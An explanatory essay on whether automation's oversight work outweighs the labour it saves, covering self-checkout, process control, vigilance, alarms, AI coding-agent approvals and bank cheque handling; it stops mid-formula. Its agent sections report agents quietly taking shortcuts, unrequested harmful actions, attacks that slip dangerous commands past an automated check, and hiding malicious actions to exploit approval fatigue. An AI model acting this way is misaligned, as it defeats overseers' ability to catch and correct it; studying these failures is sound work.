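# Does automating a task create more human oversight work than it saves?

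## What oversight work is and how to compare it with the labour saved

Oversight work is the human work that exists because a machine has taken over a task. People watch the machine while it runs, handle the cases it cannot finish, check its output, and maintain it. Engineers and psychologists first studied this work in power networks, process plants and cockpits. Researchers now also study it among programmers who use AI agents, which are systems that take many actions in a row, such as running code or sending messages, with little human input. Organisations often automate to save labour, and whether they succeed depends on whether oversight takes fewer hours than the task used to take.

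At a supermarket self-checkout, customers do the scanning and payment that a cashier used to handle, and an employee supervises a group of machines. *Working on the 'Front Line' of Retail Self-checkout* (ECR Retail Loss, 2022) surveyed more than 6,000 of these supervisors at nine large retailers in the United States, Australia and Europe. Most (59%) usually worked alone, and 38% had seven or more machines to look after. They had to step in many times an hour to deal with age checks, security tags and weight alerts. Where shoppers scan goods as they walk round the shop, the supervisor also has to re-scan part of some baskets, perhaps five items out of thirty. Nearly all the respondents complained of unreliable machines, and 63% said they could not cope with the number of machines assigned to them or could cope only when the shop was quiet.

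Some errors get past the supervisor. ECR Retail Loss estimated in 2018 that every 1% of sales moved to fixed self-checkout machines adds a hundredth of a percent of sales to unexplained losses. A grocer who takes half of all sales that way would lose an extra 0.5% of sales, on top of a usual loss of perhaps 1.5%. Newer data are roughly consistent with this. Retail Customer Experience, in *Self-checkout shrink problem ongoing* (2026), reported on a University of Leicester study of 39 retailers, in which losses rose by an average of 22% in the first year after stores installed the machines. Stores with self-checkout lost 33% more than comparable stores without it, but the 22% figure is the better guide because stores that adopt the machines may differ in other ways. Shoppers failed to scan an item in between 1% and 4.8% of transactions. Some of these errors are easy to prevent. According to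 the University of Leicester, customers correct themselves more than 80% of the time after an on-screen prompt to check or re-scan an item.

Self-checkout saves cashiers' hours. ECR Retail Loss accepts that it has often let retailers cut labour costs considerably, and 54% of transactions in stores that have the machines now go through them. Retailers' enthusiasm may be cooling. TechSpot, in *Retailers are pulling back from self-checkout after years of theft* (2026), reported that only about a third of surveyed retailers plan to invest in the technology this year, significantly fewer than in 2025. Neither usage nor investment plans can show whether the machines save labour on balance. That requires comparing the hours saved with the hours of oversight added, and the Leicester researchers themselves called for stronger return-on-investment analysis.

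### Bainbridge's argument from process control

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why people remain in automated systems. It deals mainly with the process industries, where computers had begun to take over the control of continuous production from operators. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient will try to design them out, but can automate only what he or she knows how to specify. The operator is left with the tasks the designer "cannot think how to automate". These can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them.

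Bainbridge sorted the work that automation leaves to the operator into two categories: monitoring the automatic system, and taking over or calling someone more experienced if it goes wrong. Automation makes both kinds of work harder.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again and have to correct their own mistakes as well as the original fault. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator called in by an alarm has no such chance. Since a takeover usually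 means that something is already wrong, an operator whose skills have declined has to do work that needs more skill than average.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance research has found that people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. Nor can anyone check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because the plant installed it to decide faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant automated those decisions because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see on what basis the operator should overrule the computer.

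Bainbridge concluded from this that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the most spending on operator training. The paper also quotes a 1975 list by Bibby and colleagues of what people still do in highly automated systems such as power networks: "supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement". Researchers were therefore already counting maintenance as human work, although Bainbridge concentrated on the control room.

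All of this concerns the kind of work that is left. Bainbridge mentioned costs in passing (simulators, absenteeism, products too cheap to justify automating every stage) but never compared the hours or the money before and after. Bainbridge argued that automation may expand the *problems* with the human operator, which is compatible with a large fall in the number of operators. The paper's closest thing to a measurement of labour is a pair of experiments by Ephrath, which had mixed results. In one, reported in 1980, performance was worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. In the other, with Young, manual control was better for a single control loop, but an autopilot was better in a complex cockpit simulation.

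Later assessments have mostly upheld the argument without adding the missing comparison. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017) matched Bainbridge's predictions with accidents, some of which Strauch had helped investigate for the US National Transportation Safety Board. One accident, on a cruise ship, closely resembles Bainbridge's description of an operator who takes over and sets the process oscillating. The captain and his deputy entered the wrong sea state into an automated navigation system, and the ship began to wander. The second mate, who had just taken over the watch and did not know about the settings, steered by hand, as the training manuals advise. The swings grew until the ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured.

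Accidents picked because they fit a theory cannot show how often the theory holds. Baxter, Rooksby, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found the same ironies in case studies from three domains, but acknowledged that relying on reported cases made it hard to tell how widespread they are. But Strauch also recorded that accidents in aviation, chemical refining and nuclear power had become rarer as automation spread. In 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States; when Strauch wrote, the last fatal one involving a commercial jet had happened four years earlier. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, judged the original warnings still relevant to AI and added five new ironies. These are all judgements about performance and safety, and a safer system may need more labour or less.

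### Four kinds of oversight work

To count the hours, it helps to sort them by what makes them grow.

*Monitoring* is watching an automated process while it runs, ready to step in if it goes wrong. It takes more hours the longer the process runs, and fewer as each person's fan-out rises. Fan-out is the number of machines or agents a person can attend to at once. A self-checkout supervisor with seven machines has a nominal fan-out of seven, but 84% of the supervisors in the ECR Retail Loss survey thought the best ratio was between one and six machines per supervisor.

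*Exception handling* is work on the cases that the automation cannot finish and hands to a person, such as a wine purchase that needs an age check. The hours it takes grow with the number of cases and with the exception rate, the share of cases that become exceptions.

*Output checking* means examining finished work to decide whether to accept, correct or redo it, as when the supervisor re-scans part of a basket. Here management can choose to check everything, a sample or nothing.

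*Upkeep* is repairing, updating and adapting the automation. It depends on how often the automation breaks and how often the conditions it works in change, and hardly at all on how many cases it handles each month.

In practice, the kinds of oversight work overlap. A supervisor who clears a weight alert on one machine while watching six others is handling an exception and monitoring in the same minute, and that minute should be counted only once.

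Software developers who use AI agents divide the work somewhat differently. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in the summer of 2025. They found four forms of oversight, in order of time: setting limits and standing instructions beforehand, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Developers rarely watched the agent work, and they discussed review the most. Standing instructions, which one participant described as "constantly maintaining, improving, and iterating", count as upkeep here. Joint planning has no equivalent in a factory or at a checkout, because nobody there briefs the machine for each case. Where people do, the briefing time should be added to the oversight time for every case. The sample is small and mostly from one company,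 and the tools have changed since 2025, so the study is better evidence that these forms of work exist than of their proportions.

### The accounting

Suppose that an office handles N cases a month and that each takes H hours by hand. The manual work comes to

N·H hours.

After automation, people spend

W + N·e·X + N·(1 − e)·q·R + U hours,

where W is the time spent watching, e the exception rate, X the hours per exception, q the share of the remaining cases that somebody checks, R the hours per check, and U the upkeep. The difference between the two totals is the saving in hours.

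The figures below are for an invented office that handles 10,000 cases a month, at half an hour each. One person at a time keeps watch round the clock, which takes 730 hours a month, and two people work full time on upkeep.

| Item | Calculation | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | 10,000 × 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Watching (W) | one post, day and night | 730 |
| Exceptions | 10,000 × 15% × 1 hour | 1,500 |
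| Output checks | 8,500 × 10% × 10 minutes | 142 |
| Upkeep (U) | two posts at 160 hours | 320 |
| All oversight work | | about 2,690 |
| Saving | | about 2,310 |

So the office creates about 2,690 hours of new work and still saves 46% of its labour. Only about one case in seven becomes an exception, but each exception takes twice as long as an ordinary case did by hand, so exceptions account for more than half of the new hours. Output checks take very little time. Even if the office checked every finished case, the checks would take about 1,420 hours and it would still save more than 1,000, because checking a case takes ten minutes, while doing it by hand took thirty.

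The break-even point is the value at which the saving falls to zero. Setting the two totals equal and solving for the exception rate gives

e = (H − q·R − (W + U)/N) / (X − q·R),

which here is about 38.5%. Above that rate the office would do better to process everything by hand. Each additional percentage point of exceptions costs it about 98 hours a month.

The number of cases matters as much as the exception rate. Watching and upkeep take 1,050 hours however many cases arrive. At 1,000 cases a month, doing the work manually would take only 500 hours, so automating it would add work even if there were no exceptions. With exceptions at 15%, the office needs about 3,130 cases a month to break even. Software that saves labour at a large bank can therefore add to it at a small one.

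The net saving depends on wages, running costs and losses from missed errors as well as hours. Suppose clerks, watchers and checkers cost $30 an hour, while the specialists who handle exceptions and upkeep cost $60. The manual work would then have cost $150,000 a month and the oversight work would cost about $135,000, a saving of 10% in wages compared with 46% in hours. Suppose also that 1% of the 8,500 cases the machine finishes contain an error that a clerk would not have made, and that the sample check catches every error in the cases it covers. About 76 errors a month would still get through. At $100 each, they would cost some $7,650, leaving roughly $7,000 of the monthly wage saving to pay for licences and computing.

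Sums of this kind face a serious objection. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, criticised the old engineering practice of dividing tasks according to lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". They argued that such quantitative allocation fails because the real effects of automation are qualitative, as people change their skills and routines in response. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, made a related point about what they call the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. They noted that Bainbridge did not address it explicitly. In their view, the substitution generally works only if the parts of a system do not interact, and in work they nearly always do.

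The objection rules out using values of H, X and R measured before the change, because they will not hold afterwards. Better automation takes the easy cases first, so the remaining exceptions are harder, and staff who no longer do the ordinary cases get slower at the hard ones. If the exception rate in the example fell from 15% to 5% while the time per exception rose from one hour to three, the office would spend the same 1,500 hours as before. The comparison is still meaningful if an organisation measures its hours once people have adapted, because its figures then include the changed routines, apart from slow effects such as the loss of skills it will want in a future emergency.

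### Three separate claims

Complaints about automation tend to treat three claims as one: that it creates new work, that the new work exceeds the labour saved, and that the new work falls on somebody else. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Automation almost certainly creates new work, and both Bainbridge's argument and the supermarket example support this. But even a long list of new duties is not evidence of a loss until someone compares the hours they take with the hours saved. The office in the example has 2,690 hours of new work and is still much better off.

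Whether oversight takes more work than automation saves depends on the exception rate, the volume and the labour each check takes. In Ephrath's first experiment it took more, in the sense that the operators kept doing the original task and also checked the computer.

Automation can shift work onto other people even when it reduces the total. At a self-checkout, for example, the customer does the scanning. Kwak, a researcher at Ewha Womans University in Seoul, compared self-checkout with staffed lanes in a Polish shop and found that self-checkout transactions took longer on average, although shoppers there bought fewer things. The remaining staff may also take on some of the work. In *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, the Shift Project used data from more than 14,000 workers at 135 large American service firms to examine whether shops with self-checkout had cut too many staff. If the machines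 reliably do the cashiers' work, a smaller workforce can still meet the need, which the researchers call true technical substitution. Otherwise, the shop is understaffed, and the remaining workers have to fix the machines and pacify customers.

Much the same has happened with AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that almost all of it now falls on users. They say companies tell users to review and double-check without giving them the means to do it well. This is a position paper and does not measure the hours involved.

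Any total therefore depends on whose hours it includes. The office in the example saves about 2,310 hours over 10,000 cases, or just under fourteen minutes a case. If the new system takes each applicant fourteen minutes longer than the old one did, the office still saves the same time, but the office and its applicants together save nothing.

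## Monitoring a process that usually works

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay by radar for German submarines. The observers were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. In his clock test, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported the rare double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, the decline was typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

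*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth found urging volunteers to be especially attentive had no effect, while a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking. In some experiments with as many as 36 sources to watch, the decline was slight or absent even after several hours, although the volunteers still missed many signals.

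Rare signals are harder to catch than frequent ones, so a process that seldom fails is hard to monitor. Breaks help, but they take up staff time. The hypothetical office described earlier uses 730 hours a month to keep one person on watch day and night. If its watchers alternated half an hour on and half an hour off, and did nothing useful during the breaks, the watch would take 1,460 hours, and the office's monthly saving would fall from about 2,310 hours to 1,580. The saving would not fall if they could do other work between watches.

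### Complacency and workload

Many employers give the person monitoring an automated process other work to do at the same time, so that automation saves labour even though someone must stay in the control room. But people monitor badly under these conditions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency, in which people check an automated process too little because they expect it to work. It found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices and is not cured by simple practice. Similarly, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), also a review, found that drivers who take up other activities while the car drives itself are less aware of the situation than those driving by hand.

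Automation often makes the work easier. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, from systems that only gather or analyse information to systems that choose and carry out actions. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how strongly more automation correlated with better or worse results, from −1 to +1.

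Routine performance clearly improved with more automation, with an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments. Workload fell on average too, but less consistently (−0.24). In the 12 experiments where people reported how hard they were working, workload fell with more automation in six, showed no relationship in four and rose in two. In three of eight experiments, people also did better at a second task while the automation worked, which suggests that they had attention to spare.

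When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had worked with more automation did worse (−0.34, nine experiments). They also tended to know less about what was going on. The damage was greatest where automation had moved from analysing information to choosing actions, although few experiments tested this.

Most of the participants were students, and the method counted statistically significant differences without measuring how large they were. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex work settings. Lower workload also doesn't necessarily mean fewer hours. An operator who finds a shift easier still works all of it, so the employer saves labour only by giving that operator more machines or other tasks, which brings complacency back.

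### Alarms

An alarm is supposed to spare people from constant watching. In a control room it can fail at this by sounding too often.

Alarm floods arise because the parts of a plant are connected. If a pump stops, the flow behind it falls, a tank fills, a temperature drifts, and each change sets off its own alarm. The operator has to find the original fault among its consequences when there is least time to do it. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guideline, rates an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as very likely manageable for an operator. Under the American standard ISA-18.2, more than ten in ten minutes count as a flood. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales. That is about 125 per operator every ten minutes, over twelve times the American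 threshold.

Even without a flood, most alarms for a rare fault will be false unless the detector is extremely good. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of faults and also raises an alarm in 2% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If p is the share of checks in which there is a fault, the share of alarms that are real is

0.99p / (0.99p + 0.02(1 − p)).

The table applies this to 100,000 checks, assuming that an operator needs five minutes to look into each alarm.

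| | Fault in 1 of 1,000 checks | Fault in 1 of 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 100 | 10 |
| Real alarms | 99 | about 10 |
| False alarms | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Hours spent on alarms | about 175 | about 167 |
| Hours per fault found | 1.8 | 17 |

Making the process ten times more reliable hardly changes the operator's work, because nearly all of it comes from false alarms. The detector would have to produce one-twentieth as many false alarms for half of the alarms in the first column to be real. The plant could reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but the detector would then miss more faults. An operator who has learned that 95 out of 100 alarms are false also has good reason to respond slowly to the next one.

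### Approving an agent's actions or stepping in

People who use AI agents have the same choice between watching and waiting for a signal. They can have the agent ask permission before each action, or let it run and interrupt when something looks wrong. Approving each action takes more time as the agent does more, so letting it run saves time, provided the user notices trouble.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people oversee Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving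 everything to stepping in when needed. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting or more skilled from the start.

Intervening seems to take little work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent had also taken over some of the monitoring. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. These figures exclude the time people spent watching without intervening, which is short for the median turn of about 45 seconds. But the longest turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch for that long.

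Requiring users to approve each action was a weak safeguard. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

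An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it let through. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a person spends five seconds on each prompt. If reviewers stopped 13.6% of such commands, as the testers did, they would review about 73,500 prompts, taking about 100 hours, for every dangerous command they stopped.

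Anthropic sells the product and wanted to make auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on code they cared about, and people may be more careful with their own files. But data from real use also favor auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked the automated check with commands designed to get past it, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions in high-stakes changes to live systems.

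Users are more critical when the decision is larger. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Reviewing one plan may therefore be a better use of a person's attention than approving fifty commands.

### Approval fatigue

Extra oversight can make a system less safe if people review less carefully as they are asked to approve more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most chosen to be hard to judge. An automated guard scores the risk of each action and either allows it or passes it to a simulated human reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%.

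When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy was to refer 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When the guard referred every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, because the reviewer was exhausted by the time many of them arrived. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy was to refer 72% of the actions, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when the guard referred everything.

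Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. Anthropic's experiment supports the downward slope, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. It also suggests that the curve starts much too high. Turan's reviewer begins by catching everything, but the testers caught about one dangerous command in six even at the start, so fatigue explains only part of what they missed.

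Attackers can also exploit fatigue. Turan simulated an adversary who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When the guard referred only 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, and Microsoft argued for referring only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people.

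Mitchell and colleagues think the damage lasts longer than a session. They extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to the users of AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". This could also affect the agents. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system will learn to write summaries that discourage scrutiny. The evidence for lasting damage is thinner than the evidence for fatigue. It includes developers' own accounts of boredom and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, but neither measured how well people oversee agents.

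Mitchell and colleagues propose several practical remedies. A system can group related actions so that a person reviews them together, and software can do the checks that need no judgement. An employer can rotate reviewers, have them do some of the work without AI, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers notice them. The last three remedies take working time, which belongs in the total for oversight work. Mitchell and colleagues do not estimate how much time.

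### Why better agents can be harder to watch

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a paper for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that the problem may get worse as agents improve, because people relax when an agent is nearly always right and its remaining failures are less obvious. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks.

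The laboratory's scientists run agents on a task under set conditions and then examine the output, the logs and the record of the agent's steps, rather than watching the agents work. In some cases an agent appeared to have completed its task, but the scientists found on closer review that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Someone watching for a crash or an error message would have seen nothing wrong. Unlike most users of agents, these scientists were also looking for failures.

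Active users can miss such failures too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, found that participants ran tests and inspected the results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed defects as on tasks where they found them. An employer therefore cannot judge oversight by how busy or confident the overseers are.

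This makes vigilance difficult to pay for. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's magazine, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the school argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose that reviewing an output carefully takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, and that the employer discovers a careless review only when an error slips through, and then withholds the reviewer's pay. If one output in ten is wrong, a reviewer who stops looking loses that pay one time in ten, so the pay must be at least $10 per output to make the effort worthwhile. If one output in a thousand is wrong, it must be at least $1,000. A diligent reviewer is paid every time, so the employer has to spend the full amount.

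Few employers would pay for vigilance when errors are rare and cheap. If an error costs $100 and occurs once in a thousand outputs, reviewing an output is worth at most ten cents. Bastani and Cachon expect that some organisations will rationally drop the human and accept occasional failures, while others will delay adopting the AI or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert. Dropping the review saves money when errors are cheap, but when errors are rare and very expensive, employers want reviewers to stay vigilant and cannot easily pay them to do so.

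Planted errors would help. If the employer plants one error in every ten outputs, it can detect carelessness about as often as it could when the AI was bad, and the pay at stake can fall back to around $10. The reviewer also has errors to find more often, and frequent signals improved detection in the vigilance experiments. Reviewers who take pride in their work may need less incentive, although the Wharton researchers do not think professional norms are enough when the AI rarely fails.

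### Laws that require a human overseer

Some laws require human oversight regardless of how much work it takes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions. People assigned to oversee such a system must be able to monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

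The best-known objection to such rules is that people often cannot provide the oversight the rules require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that the evidence did not support their reliance on human overseers. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because having a human involved makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts blame from the agency that chose it to the person overseeing it. Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it effectively, before using it.

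Defenders of human oversight reply that overseers have usually lacked the conditions they need. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists conditions including authority to intervene, relevant expertise, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation. It also raises the question of how often people would have to intervene and how much effort that would take. Mitchell and colleagues likewise see poor oversight as a reason to design for the overseer's needs. They reject the idea that better alignment will soon make oversight unnecessary, since safety rules require it now and agents still fail.

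This reply is reasonable, but it makes compliance more expensive, because giving overseers training, time and breaks uses up some of the hours that automation was supposed to save. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that even where effective oversight is possible, its cost can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. Good conditions also don't guarantee good results. Mackworth's volunteers had nothing to do but watch the clock, and they still missed signals. Green's demand for evidence is therefore the stronger position, and a deployer could meet part of it cheaply by planting errors and counting how many its overseers catch.

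## Handling the cases the machine cannot finish

Some automated systems need little watching because they stop and alert a person when they cannot finish a case. A bank's computer sets aside a cheque that would overdraw an account, and a driverless car calls a remote assistant when something blocks its lane. People then work only on these exceptions, which are usually a small share of all cases but can take up most of the remaining labour.

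### Why exceptions take longer

Engineers automate the cases that are easiest to automate, and these are often quick for people too. Because of this selection effect, the cases left for people take longer on average than cases did before automation, even if nobody works more slowly.

In the invented office from the accounting example, an average case took half an hour by hand, and an exception takes an hour. Suppose the hard cases had always taken an hour. They made up 15% of cases but 30% of the manual work. The other 85% took just under 25 minutes each, so automating them removes only 70% of the labour, and the time spent on watching, checks and upkeep reduces that saving further. The share of the old labour that remains, before that added work, is e·X/H, where e is the exception rate, X is the time per exception and H is the old average time per case.

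The average handling time may double after automation because the cases left for staff are harder, and a manager may wrongly conclude that the staff have become slower. But staff can also slow down because they are out of practice, like Bainbridge's plant operators. To distinguish the two causes, an organisation needs records of how long people took to handle the same kinds of case before automation.

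Some exceptions are easy for people. Software may fail to read a scrawled number that a clerk reads at a glance, and a self-checkout machine cannot judge a customer's age. When exceptions are of this kind, they may take less time than the average case did before automation, and the employer does not need better-paid people to handle them.

### Cheques in a large American bank

In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) followed two departments of a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank, through the same change of technology. In 1994 the bank began photographing every cheque and using software to read the amount.

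The downstairs department processed 2.8 million deposited cheques a day. One operator used to remove the staples, type in the amounts and check that each deposit added up. By 1999 the software could read 57% of the cheques, and the bank had split the remaining work into three jobs. The number of workers per million cheques fell from 67 in 1988 to 53 in 1998. The old job had paid $10.03 an hour in 1998 dollars. Removing staples now paid less, at $9.51, but tracing errors in deposits paid more, at $11, and the fastest typists, who typed in the amounts the software could not read, earned $13.50 with bonuses.

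About 3% of cheques went upstairs as exceptions, because the account was overdrawn, the customer had stopped the payment or the amount was large enough to require a signature check. A bank without computers would also have had to resolve these cases. Each clerk used to handle one type of exception, and three clerks might search the same box for the same cheque. The bank first reorganised the work so that one clerk handled every exception on a given set of accounts, and then gave the clerks images of the cheques.

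| | Clerks for 65,000 exceptions a day | Exceptions per clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 650 | 100 |
| After the reorganisation (end of 1995) | 530 | 123 |
| After imaging (end of 1996) | 470 | 138 |

Two-thirds of the saving in clerks came from the reorganisation and a third from imaging. The bank could have reorganised years earlier, but Autor and colleagues suggest that the business case may have become compelling only once managers knew imaging was coming.

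Average pay rose from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour, because the clerks now had broader skills that other banks also wanted. Multiplying the number of clerks by their average pay gives an hourly wage bill of about $6,900 before and $6,350 after, so the bank cut its clerks by 28% but its wage bill by only about 8%. The $10.64 figure leaves out the fifth of the staff in higher grades, so the saving was probably somewhat larger. Retraining 530 clerks for 80 hours each took about 42,000 hours, which a department with 180 fewer clerks recovers in six weeks.

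Clerks handled each exception faster after the changes, so the case doesn't support the idea that leftover work always gets slower. But exceptions can take most of the labour. In 1998 the downstairs department needed 148 workers for 2.8 million cheques, while 65,000 exceptions needed 470. About three-quarters of the staff were working on exceptions, and each exception took more than a hundred times as much labour as an ordinary cheque. A bank in that position gains far more from speeding up its exceptions than from automating the last of its routine work.

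### Common problems and rare ones

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gives a general economic account of why organisations send unusual cases to specialists. In its model, some problems are common and others rare, and learning to solve each additional kind takes effort. Teaching everyone to solve the rare ones would be wasteful, so workers learn the common ones and pass the rest up to a specialist, who passes on whatever he or she cannot solve.

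The specialist spends time on every request, including those that he or she cannot solve. Suppose that each worker meets one problem an hour and solves a share F of them, and that a request takes h hours of the specialist's time. One specialist can then serve

n = 1 / (h·(1 − F))

workers. If workers solve 80% of their problems and a request takes six minutes, one specialist can serve 50 of them. If they solve 90%, the number doubles to 100. But if the requests that remain take twelve minutes each, it falls back to 50, and the selection effect has cancelled the improvement.

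In Garicano's model, workers learn less and ask the specialist more often when asking becomes easier. If learning becomes easier instead, they solve more problems themselves, so the specialist can serve more workers.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs add AI to a model of this kind and find that the effect depends on how advanced the AI is. A basic AI that can work on its own takes over routine work and pushes people towards solving the exceptions. An advanced one becomes the specialist that solves the exceptions, and people move towards routine work. Having the machine do the easy cases while people keep the hard ones is therefore only one possible outcome. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only advise benefits the least knowledgeable, although total output is higher with autonomous AI.

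These models describe who does which work, and the people in them always have work to do, so the models cannot show whether automation saves labour on balance. They also assume that a worker knows when to ask for help. If a machine gets a case wrong without detecting the error, it produces no exception, and only someone who checks the finished work will find the mistake.

### How many machines one person can serve

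Robotics researchers have a similar formula for fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, start from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going properly again. Then

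fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

While one robot runs unattended, a person can attend to others. The number of others is the time a robot can run unattended (neglect time) divided by the time it then needs attention (interaction time). Adding the running robot gives the fan-out, the total number of robots one person can handle. If each robot runs for 58 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the fan-out is 58/2 + 1 = 30.

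Neglect time and interaction time both depend on people's choices as well as on the robot. Neglect time is shorter when the performance standard is stricter, or when a user distrusts the robot and intervenes early. Making a robot slower lengthens neglect time, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, which improves the measure but worsens the result if the aim is to reach a destination quickly. Interaction time is hard to observe because most of the effort is mental, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured fan-out and the robots' activity time and calculated the interaction effort from them.

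Crandall and colleagues treat the formula as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. Thirty machines would keep one person busy the whole hour, and each would get help immediately only if they stopped one at a time, two minutes apart. Real machines stop at irregular times, so sometimes three need help together and two have to wait, while at other times the person is idle.

Industrial engineers studied this problem in factories long before there were robots to supervise. They call it machine interference, or the machine-repair queue. The Swedish telephone engineer Conny Palm published a solution in 1947 for repairs of randomly varying length, and H. Ashcroft published one in 1950 for repairs that all take the same time. In Palm's version, let N be the number of machines and r the average attention time divided by the average running time, here 2/58. The share of time in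 which no machine needs attention is

P₀ = 1 / Σ [N! / (N − k)!]·rᵏ, summed over k from 0 to N.

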